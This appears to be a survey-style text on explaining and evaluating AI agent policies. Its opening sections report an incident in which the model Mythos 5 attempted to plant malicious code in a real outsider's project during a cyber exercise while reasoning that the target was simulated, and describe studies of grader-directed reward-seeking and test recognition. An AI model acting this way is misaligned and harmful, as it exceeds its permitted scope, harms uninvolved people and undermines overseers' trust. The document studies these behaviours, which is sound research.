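The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used replay to investigate an incident involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, AISI staff gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the exercise. In its reasoning, it had described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

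The model may have attacked because it lacked evidence that its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by supplying that evidence. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the agent's earlier text, which would otherwise become too long for the model to read. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet.

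The model continued from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. Another language model generated the responses to its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications did not reduce the rate of attack. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in 25 out of 25 runs, where "continuing" included preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. The true rate is therefore at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise once it had been given about four clarifications. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 out of 25 runs, consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

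Lack of information therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 continued from this point. It might have known that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, or it might have reasoned its way into dismissing the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, they also asked the model after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer it had worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

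The model's arguments were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But each answer comes from a separate continuation that begins with a question, so the answers don't establish what the model relied on during the attack.

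The replay's starting point also limits what the result shows. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, and the replay began from the most serious one. The 100% rate describes what the model does after reaching that point, not how often it gets there. By then the model had already made its plan, and planning mattered most in the blackmail scenario. The same clarifications might have worked better before the model chose a target.

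Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
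| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's stated reason for stopping was usually that the attack would fail, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because many runs contained a mixture of them.

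### Motives that earn the same reward

In CoinRun, going right and going for the coin earned the same reward until researchers moved the coin. A language model's behaviour can be similarly ambiguous. The model may do what its users and developers want, or it may do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both motives lead to the same behaviour and score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two motives by creating a conflict between the grader and another authority.

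In one test, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when the prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. But models can discount claims in a prompt, so Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks.

They train two copies of the model. The documents for one copy imply that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the developers prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

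$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the developers' preference. If the copies use list comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed tendency to use list comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. The gap would be negative if the model's use of them followed the developers' preference. With 100 programs from each copy, the standard error would again be 0.061, but this ignores chance differences between the two rounds of training.

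Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more in a late version of o3 than in an early one. A model could therefore score well on such a test simply because it believes the grader is rewarding honesty.

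Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose motives they had some independent reason to know. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the model before that training. A second such model changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression of it. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the test identified the right authority each time.

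The test can't determine whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Unlike replay, it also involves extra training that changes the policy. The results therefore describe the retrained copies, and researchers have to assume that the original has the same motive.

### Cost, tools and recognised tests

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens, and sampling 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences would take about 30 million tokens per solution, even if each set of continuations served as both the "with" case for one sentence and the "without" case for the next. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. To study how a model judged job applicants, they used a design that needs less compute, generating 500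 solutions for each version of an application, resampling only once from each sentence, and grouping similar sentences. This gives the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in a particular run.

Tools cause a different problem, because an agent can't unsend an email and a website may have changed by the time of the replay. AISI avoided this by using invented tool responses, but the consequences are then partly another model's predictions, which can be wrong, as with any world model. Edited summaries can also be unnatural. After the researchers added their clarifications and the instruction not to attack, Mythos 5's reasoning included comments on contradictions in the text.

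Models may also recognise that a replay isn't real. In 89% of its runs in the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. A model may behave worse than it otherwise would if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected such a test more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

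Still, they recommend taking harmful behaviour seriously even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, because that description can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the models connected.

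## Whether the explanations are faithful to the policy

In the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the model produced its own outputs, but another language model made up the responses to its tool calls. Developers can run a gridworld or video-game agent in the simulator where it trained, so no model has to make up the environment's responses. Unlike an imitation of the policy, the resulting rollout contains only actions that the policy took there.

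This guarantee covers only the states in the rollout and only that simulator. People usually want to learn more from an explanation, such as what will happen in the real environment and what the agent will do in situations they haven't seen, and extending the explanation to those cases can introduce errors.

### Where errors enter

The simulator may be wrong. In the nine-cell gridworld, the detour earns 1.81 and the icy route earns 1.66 on average when the agent slips with probability 0.2. If the simulator used 0.18 instead, the icy route would average 1.96 in simulation. A developer would then wrongly conclude that the agent's detour was the worse route, even though every rollout recorded the policy's actions correctly.

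Foils make such errors more likely when the simulator is a learned world model, because the model learns from what agents usually do and a foil is something the agent doesn't do. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls rollouts that are coherent but causally wrong "counterfactual hallucination", and warns that a model can predict ordinary outcomes accurately and still get counterfactual ones wrong.

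*Counterfactual World Models* proves that ordinary records, however many, can't by themselves show what a different action would have led to under the same chance events. Suppose a driver picks one of two roads at random each day, and each road is jammed on half of all days. The driver's records look the same whether the roads always jam together or one is jammed exactly when the other is clear. But on a day when the driver got stuck, the other road would also have been jammed in the first case and clear in the second.

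The paper's remedy starts from what actually happened and adds the predicted effect of changing the action:

$$\hat{y}_b = y + (m_b - m_a)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $b$ is the alternative, $y$ is the observed outcome, $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the outcomes that the world model predicts for the two actions, and $\hat{y}_b$ is the estimated outcome of $b$. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres on its actual heading and 6 metres on another. If the boat actually travels 13 metres, the estimate for the other heading is 9 metres. On four simulated systems, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction works when the effects of the action and the disturbance add together, as those of an engine and a current do. It can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the action,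 as when a worn motor delivers only part of the thrust.

Translating states into concepts can hide important differences. Suppose an explanation of the gridworld uses only the concepts "next to the hole" and "at the goal". Both routes start and end next to the hole, and the icy route also passes it in the middle. If the agent didn't slip, a method that compares sets of concepts, like van der Waa and colleagues', would find no difference between the routes, although only the icy route can end in the hole.

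A selection of accurate rollouts can also mislead. For instance, a viewer who mistakes REACT's deliberately varied runs for a random sample may misjudge how often the agent fails.

Summaries in words reflect the assumptions of whoever writes them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. The researchers chose states where both strategies led to the same action. GPT-4, given no information about the agent's other behaviour, identified the strategy correctly in 70% of these cases for the agents that cleared rubble and in none for the agents that explored. Its answers seem to reflect an assumption that every agent in a rescue task puts rescuing first. Adding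 examples of the exploring agents' behaviour left the score for those agents at zero.

Accuracy for the exploring agents rose to 90% when the prompt included the relevant rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. But even with those rules, GPT-4 named the agent's exact goal in only 35% of cases. Each figure comes from 20 explanations. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so Zhang and colleagues knew the right answers. If the policy were a trained network, the tree could also misrepresent it.

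Readers add their own errors when they extend an explanation to new states. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) simulated two kinds of reader. An imitating reader assumes that the agent will do what it did in similar states. A planning reader infers the agent's apparent goal and works out how the agent would reach it. Both received the same 24 states and actions from an agent in a 9 × 9 grid of coloured tiles, in a summary designed for the planning reader. On nine new states, the planning reader predicted every action correctly and the imitating reader only one. Lage and colleagues had picked those states to preserve the contrast, but across all the states outside the summary the accuracies were 91% and 24%. Because the summary was accurate, the difference came entirely from how the readers generalised.

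### Testing an explanation by prediction

Simulatability tests can detect many of these errors. An observer reads the explanation and predicts what the policy will do in new states, and the score is the share of correct predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. The study tests observers before and after they see the explanation. Without the earlier test, a score of 82% might sound impressive even if the observer could have predicted 80% of the actions without the explanation.

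Language models are cheaper observers than people, but they can often guess a model's output without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score only 50%. With no explanations or examples, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Giving them explanations usually improved their predictions little.

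Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" stopped the models from guessing in this way but created another shortcut. An explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for beat all the concept-based methods in the test. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong. For a policy, the equivalent would be to test more states where it does something a sensible player wouldn't.

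*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) tests an explanation using rules extracted from it instead of an observer. Its measures include the share of recorded states that no rule covers, how often the rules choose the same action as the policy, and the reward the agent earns when the rules control it. The reward is the weakest evidence of faithfulness, because rules that earn more than the policy would score higher while describing it less accurately.

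### Checking claims by running the policy

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (May 2026) presents FAX, a method that checks an explanation against the policy before the user sees it. FAX is for systems in which a language model uses explanation tools to answer questions about a policy. In the main experiment, the tools were Shapley values, HIGHLIGHTS, a search for counterfactual states, and state editing, which changes chosen details of a situation and runs the policy on the result.

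The language model plans, calls the tools and drafts an answer. It then verifies the draft:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims.
2. It notes what evidence supports each claim.
3. For each claim that needs checking, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong.
4. It runs the tests and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

The tests of the draft's claims use only state editing and the counterfactual search, because both get their results by running the policy. For example, if the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, a test could remove the iron from the scene. If the agent still made the pickaxe, that would count against the claim. The final answer keeps the corroborated claims, drops or rewrites the refuted ones, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

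To evaluate FAX, the researchers built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench on the survival game Crafter. They trained three policies with different rewards, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain all three. Diamond Seeker earned extra reward for diamond-related achievements, Item Hoarder earned extra reward for a large inventory, and Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword, or when it will sleep.

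An evaluator, the language model Qwen3-32B, turns each explanation into five predictions. Each prediction pairs an edit to the state with the action that the policy should then take. A program makes the edit and runs the policy. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match the policy's real action. The evaluator also rates how informative and fluent the explanation is. The table shows averages over three runs.

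| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no fixed steps | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of verification | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The unverified explanations were almost perfectly fluent, yet they were no better a guide to the policy than the raw tool outputs. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it didn't help either. When the researchers rescored both versions of the same drafts, FAX got 0.40 and reflection 0.18, and FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. However, they didn't test an agent that could make as many extra queries to the policy as FAX without aiming them at particular claims, so part of the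 gain may come from seeing more of the policy's behaviour.

### What a score of 0.46 means

A score of 0.46 means that 2.3 of the five predictions came true on average, not that 46% of the statements in the explanations were true. "The agent collects wood when it has little" could be accurate and still lead the evaluator to predict a step to the left when the agent goes right. The score also depends on the evaluator. The same FAX explanations scored 0.46 and 0.40 in two rounds with Qwen3-32B, and 0.28 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, although FAX ranked first each time.

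A more serious weakness is that the tests for each explanation come from the explanation itself. Suppose one explanation covers 10% of the states and is always right about them, while another covers 90% and is right about 80% of those. The narrow explanation would score 1.0 and the broad one 0.8, although the narrow one would let a reader correctly predict the policy in only 10% of all states and the broad one in 72%. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend reading the score together with informativeness, which was 0.90 both with and without verification. But informativeness is a language model's impression and doesn't count the states an explanation covers. The researchers also suggest using a fixed set of test states, which would be a better check.

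FAX may have another advantage in this test. Its answers can include the results of its own state edits, so an evaluator that reuses one of those edits already has the outcome. When the researchers tested FAX on tabular data, they counted a prediction copied from the explanation as only 0.3 of a normal one, but the scoring they describe for Crafter includes no such discount. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating test results, which are true but less helpful in untested states.

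The tabular experiment also illustrates the guessing that Poché and colleagues describe. A language model without tools scored 0.74 when it explained classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, while FAX scored 0.70. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, so that general knowledge would be less useful for guessing. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

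Verification is also expensive. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version without verification.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

FAX's lead in Crafter held up when the researchers changed the evaluator, but they didn't try a different measure of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how much this choice can matter. They consider a model with four input features and an output of 20, and three explanations that give the features different importance values. They compare three established measures:

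- Infidelity, in this example, checks each value against the drop in output when that feature alone is removed.
- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two most important features remain.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those two features are removed.

| Most important features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
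|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation means, not because of a measurement error. Naming two features could mean that the model depends on them or that they are enough on their own to produce its output. The appropriate measure therefore depends on how people will use the explanation.

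They illustrate this with the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice giving the two largest contributions would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons. The Shapley values divide the score correctly, but the notice would mislead an applicant who wanted to know which single change would lower it most.

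The analysis covers feature-based explanations of prediction models, but measures of faithfulness can also disagree about explanations of policies. In the 81-cell grid, a perfect run includes 16 decisions and leaves out the other 64. Suppose explanation A correctly predicts all 16 decisions on the route and 20 of the others, while explanation B predicts 12 on the route and 60 of the others. A scores 100% on the route and 45% over the whole grid, while B scores 75% and 90%. The owner of a warehouse robot that always starts from the same dock would want A, but would want B if a second dock were about to be added.

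In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, in which a language model uses an explanation method to fix a deliberately broken agent. The method's score is how well the repaired agent performs. They have published the design but no results.

Two of the planned faults show why a faithful rollout may not be enough for a repair. In a grid with treasures worth 1 and 10, one faulty agent has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Another was trained with clipped rewards, which made both treasures appear equally valuable. If the small treasure is one step away and the large one five, both agents go for the small one, and their rollouts look the same. Their behavior differs if the large treasure is moved to two steps away. Counting only the first treasure collected, the large one is then worth 10 ×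 0.3 = 3 to the agent with the low discount factor, compared with 1 for the small one, so that agent goes for the large one. The agent trained with clipped rewards still goes for the nearer treasure. EvalXRL lets the language model run such follow-up tests.

### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) compares four counterfactual methods on a more realistic task. Self-adaptive systems change their own behaviour as conditions change. The task is a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five stations and a state of 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. At each step, the policy chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them, and how many to move, up to ten.

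Each method explains an action by finding another state in which the policy would have acted differently. GANterfactual-RL generates this state with a neural network trained on recorded data. The three versions of RACCER search for a state that the agent can reach in the simulator. The original uses a tree search, RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have led to one.

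| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14–16 hours | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All four methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 states tested. GANterfactual-RL takes a long time to prepare, so it would save time over RACCER-Advance, the fastest of the other methods, only after about 1,400 explanations. However, 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. The policy might act differently in such a state, but the state would never occur. RACCER avoids this problem because it uses only states the simulator can produce.

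Even the original RACCER, which changed the fewest features, altered about 12 of the 38, so a user would still have to guess which of them made the difference. The comparison also doesn't test whether the explanations let anyone predict the policy, so it measures their efficiency and realism more than their faithfulness. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that the methods that search the simulator struggle to scale to real-world tasks.

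### From small tasks to larger systems

Most of the evidence about consequence-based explanations comes from gridworlds, Atari games and simple control tasks. In larger systems, a rollout will still record the policy's actions correctly wherever developers can run the policy. How well the other results carry over depends on what makes the larger system difficult.

Go has simple, exact rules, so a simulated game of KataGo is as good as a real one and its rollouts contain no simulator error. But Go has so many possible positions that any selection covers only a tiny fraction of them, and KataGo's weakness went undetected in the rest. Controlling a patient's insulin involves far fewer variables, but a simulated patient may not respond like the real one. Atari experiments provide little evidence about simulator error, because developers test the policy in the same game in which they want to explain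 it.

Exact methods soon become impractical. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the connected region of states in which a policy keeps choosing the same action, and for the smallest changes to the state that alter its choice. This exact search avoids the errors of an imitation model, but it requires states described by discrete features. If each of the 38 features in the bike-sharing task had ten possible values, 342 states would differ from the current one in a single feature, 56,943 in two and about 6.1 million in three. About $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ would differ in 12, the average number of features that RACCER changed.

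State editing is also harder for a robot that sees through a camera. The Crafter policies receive a symbolic description of their surroundings, so FAX can edit any of 104 named features. A camera image has no feature called "iron" to remove, and an edited image may not resemble anything the camera would record. If no suitable tool can run the policy on an altered state, FAX can only report that a claim is unverified.

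More than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were wrong in Crafter, which is small compared with the systems that companies deploy. That result comes from one game and one language model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote both the explanations and the tests. Much stronger models are now available and may write better explanations and tests, but they would not fix an inaccurate simulator.

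## Whether the explanations help people

FAX's evaluator was a language model, and Lage and colleagues simulated both of their readers. A person watching a rollout has expectations about it and may forget or misread parts of it, so an explanation that lets a program predict a policy may not help a person.

To test whether explanations help, some user studies ask participants to predict the agent's next action or whether it will succeed. Others ask them to identify the agent's goal, choose the better of two agents, or find the action that led to a failure. Many studies also ask participants how satisfied and confident they are or how much they trust the agent, but unlike the other tasks, these questions have no correct answers.

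In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the agent in the grid with the forest and the monster, and asked which one in each pair helped more. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy over those of a single action, and explanations that gave ample information over those that gave little. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so participants may have found explanations of it trivial. The study did not test whether the preferred explanations improved anyone's predictions.

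### Predicting what the agent will do

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested predictions with 90 online participants and three scenarios built in StarCraft II. Each participant saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of help: video alone, video with causal explanations, and video with distal explanations, which also name the later action that the current one makes possible. Participants then watched four new situations per scenario and chose the agent's next action from three options or answered "I don't know". In the building scenario, where they worked with the agent, they chose their own next action instead. The table shows the share of correct answers. Each figure is based on 120 answers from 30 people.

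| Scenario | Video only | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than video alone in every scenario (p of about 0.001 or less). But that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of naming a later action, because distal explanations also contain most of what the causal ones do. Distal explanations did significantly better than causal ones only in the building scenario (p < 0.001, compared with 0.297 for fighting and 0.095 for the rescue). The researchers leave the reason open. One possibility is that when two players build something together, naming the agent's next step comes close to telling the other player what to do.

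The participants in that study had already seen the agent in similar situations. Frost and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the agent starts in a room where it usually fails. Participants watched ten videos and then repeatedly chose which of three continuations showed the real agent. Those who had seen the exploratory demonstrations were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those shown states where the policy strongly favoured one action and 4% for those shown ordinary runs. The difference was statistically significant (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05), although each group had only ten people.

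Guessing would have scored 33%, so people who watched the exploratory videos did roughly as well as chance. The other groups scored far below chance because they had seen only the agent's behaviour from its usual room, where it typically succeeded, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. The exploratory videos apparently kept people from believing that the agent always succeeds, but did not give them an accurate understanding of its behaviour.

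In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. Groups of 17 to 21 people scored 69% with exploratory videos, 64% with the strongly favoured actions and 63% with ordinary runs. The differences were not significant. Each policy in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups.

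### Identifying the agent's goal

A developer who knows an agent's goal can predict its behaviour in many situations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The study used Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. It had 100 online participants, and each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

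| Explanation | Form | Correct | People with at least 3 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did after a similar moment in training | video | 53.0% | 44 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | text and graph | 34.9% | 9 |
| The next action | text | 28.7% | 8 |
| Parts of the screen that influenced the next action | saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Guessing would get 25% of answers right, and about five people in 100 would get at least three right by luck. Participants clearly did better than chance only with the videos. With the reward forecasts, which come from the temporal reward decomposition described earlier, most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They scored close to chance on the other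 three goals.

The two explanations that showed the future did best, which supports the case for tracing consequences. But the most successful one was also the only video, and the study did not compare it with a text describing the same events. The study also had no group without explanations, so some participants might have guessed certain goals from the game screen alone.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022, published at AAAI 2023) reports a similar test of a method called SSX. SSX groups nearby states and marks "strategic states", which the agent tends to pass through on its way from one group to another. People with technical backgrounds had to decide whether an agent in a small version of Pac-Man was eating food or hunting the ghost. They answered ten questions with SSX and ten with a visual display of rules from a decision tree that imitates the policy. Across the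 32 responses analysed, accuracy was significantly higher with SSX (paired t-test, p = 0.01).

Participants could also answer "Unclear", which they did for fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations and more than 25% of the decision-tree ones. An "Unclear" answer can't count as correct, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from people declining to guess. An explanation that leaves the goal unclear is less dangerous for a developer than one that suggests the wrong goal, but both lower accuracy equally.

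### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Amitai and colleagues measured accuracy and satisfaction in their studies of COViz, which shows the agent's future beside an alternative one. Participants watched the motorway agents and judged which of two rewards each agent gave more weight to, such as driving fast or changing lanes. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, and in the second, 49 people saw three kinds. The table gives the average share of correct answers and the average satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

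| Explanation | Study 1: correct | Study 1: satisfaction | Study 2: correct | Study 2: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary video only | 0.31 | 5.40 | – | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 4.90 | 0.40 | 5.16 |
| Bar charts of expected rewards | 0.45 | 5.06 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| COViz and bar charts | 0.64 | 5.29 | 0.63 | 5.04 |

The combination did significantly better than every alternative in both studies (p = 0.002 against the summary video and p < 0.001 against the others). COViz and the bar charts did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing, which can be true only if the questions offered more than two answers, since guessing between two would score 0.50 on average.

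People were not more satisfied with the explanations that made them more accurate. In the first study, those who saw only the summary video were the most satisfied and the least accurate, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In the second, participants were least accurate with COViz and most accurate with the combination, but 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have improved people's scores with it, but the first study didn't have this problem and found almost the same advantage for the combination.

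Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar mismatch when they tested ACTER, which suggests a sequence of actions that would have prevented a failure. They divided 60 online participants into two groups and showed each ten car crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's alternative actions. The other was told which past action to change but not what to change it to. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change and choose a better one.

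The ACTER group identified the right action in 42.59% of cases and the other group in 42.22%. If the groups were equal in size, they gave 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 each. The ACTER group corrected the failure in 17.03% of cases and the other group in 18.5%, so people who had seen complete solutions were no better at finding new ones. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in identifying the action runs from about −8 to +9 percentage points.

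Yet the ACTER group rated its explanations as significantly more useful (p = 0.035), detailed (p = 0.009) and actionable (p = 0.047), and reported more confidence in its understanding (p = 0.034). These were four of eight one-tailed tests, and none of the four would pass a strict correction for running eight tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.006. The evidence that people preferred ACTER is therefore weaker than it looks. Gajcin and Dusparic are still right to worry about the rise in confidence, because a driver who wrongly believes they understand a car may rely on it when they shouldn't.

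Gajcin and Dusparic's earlier method had a better result. *RACCER* (2023) reports that people who had seen its counterfactual states predicted the agents' actions with 76.19% accuracy, and concludes that these states helped more than those from GANterfactual-RL. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest the crash task may have been harder because participants had to reason about a chain of actions, while participants in earlier studies saw one state at a time.

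In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's accuracy did not correlate with their ratings of how easy an explanation made the task or how well they understood it. More confident answers were more often correct when people saw the videos, but more often wrong when they saw the description of the next action.

Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. In the StarCraft II building scenario, 42% of participants gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones, and participants also predicted better with distal explanations. But a developer who has only the ratings can't tell whether they reflect understanding. A person can follow a clear video without learning a rule that applies to the next situation, and they have no reason to notice this unless someone tests them.

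### Indirect evidence from other prediction models

Studies of agents have not settled whether an explanation should show a single alternative. Two studies from 2026 address related questions for models that make one prediction at a time, but their evidence is indirect because these models take no actions and have no trajectories.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, which gave either one change that would alter the prediction, such as 20 more square metres of floor space (a point counterfactual), or a range of values that would alter it (an interval counterfactual). Others saw an importance score for each feature or no explanation.

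People with interval explanations estimated prices significantly better than people without explanations (p < 0.05), while people with point explanations did not (p = 0.079). In the statistical model, interval explanations reduced error by an estimated 0.164 and point explanations by an estimated 0.123. This difference was not significant, so the results don't establish that intervals are better than points.

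When participants later had to predict the model's output without seeing an explanation, no group did better than any other. The explanations had helped people use a prediction they could see but had not taught them how the model behaves. People with interval explanations also let the model decide more often, but only when they could see all the features of the house. This was sensible because people made larger errors when they decided for themselves, but the same increase in trust would do harm with a worse model.

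For agents, the closest equivalent of a point is a single alternative rollout. An engineer might learn more from being told that every pump voltage in a certain range causes an overflow than from watching one run at 2.5 volts. None of the agent studies described here tested such ranges.

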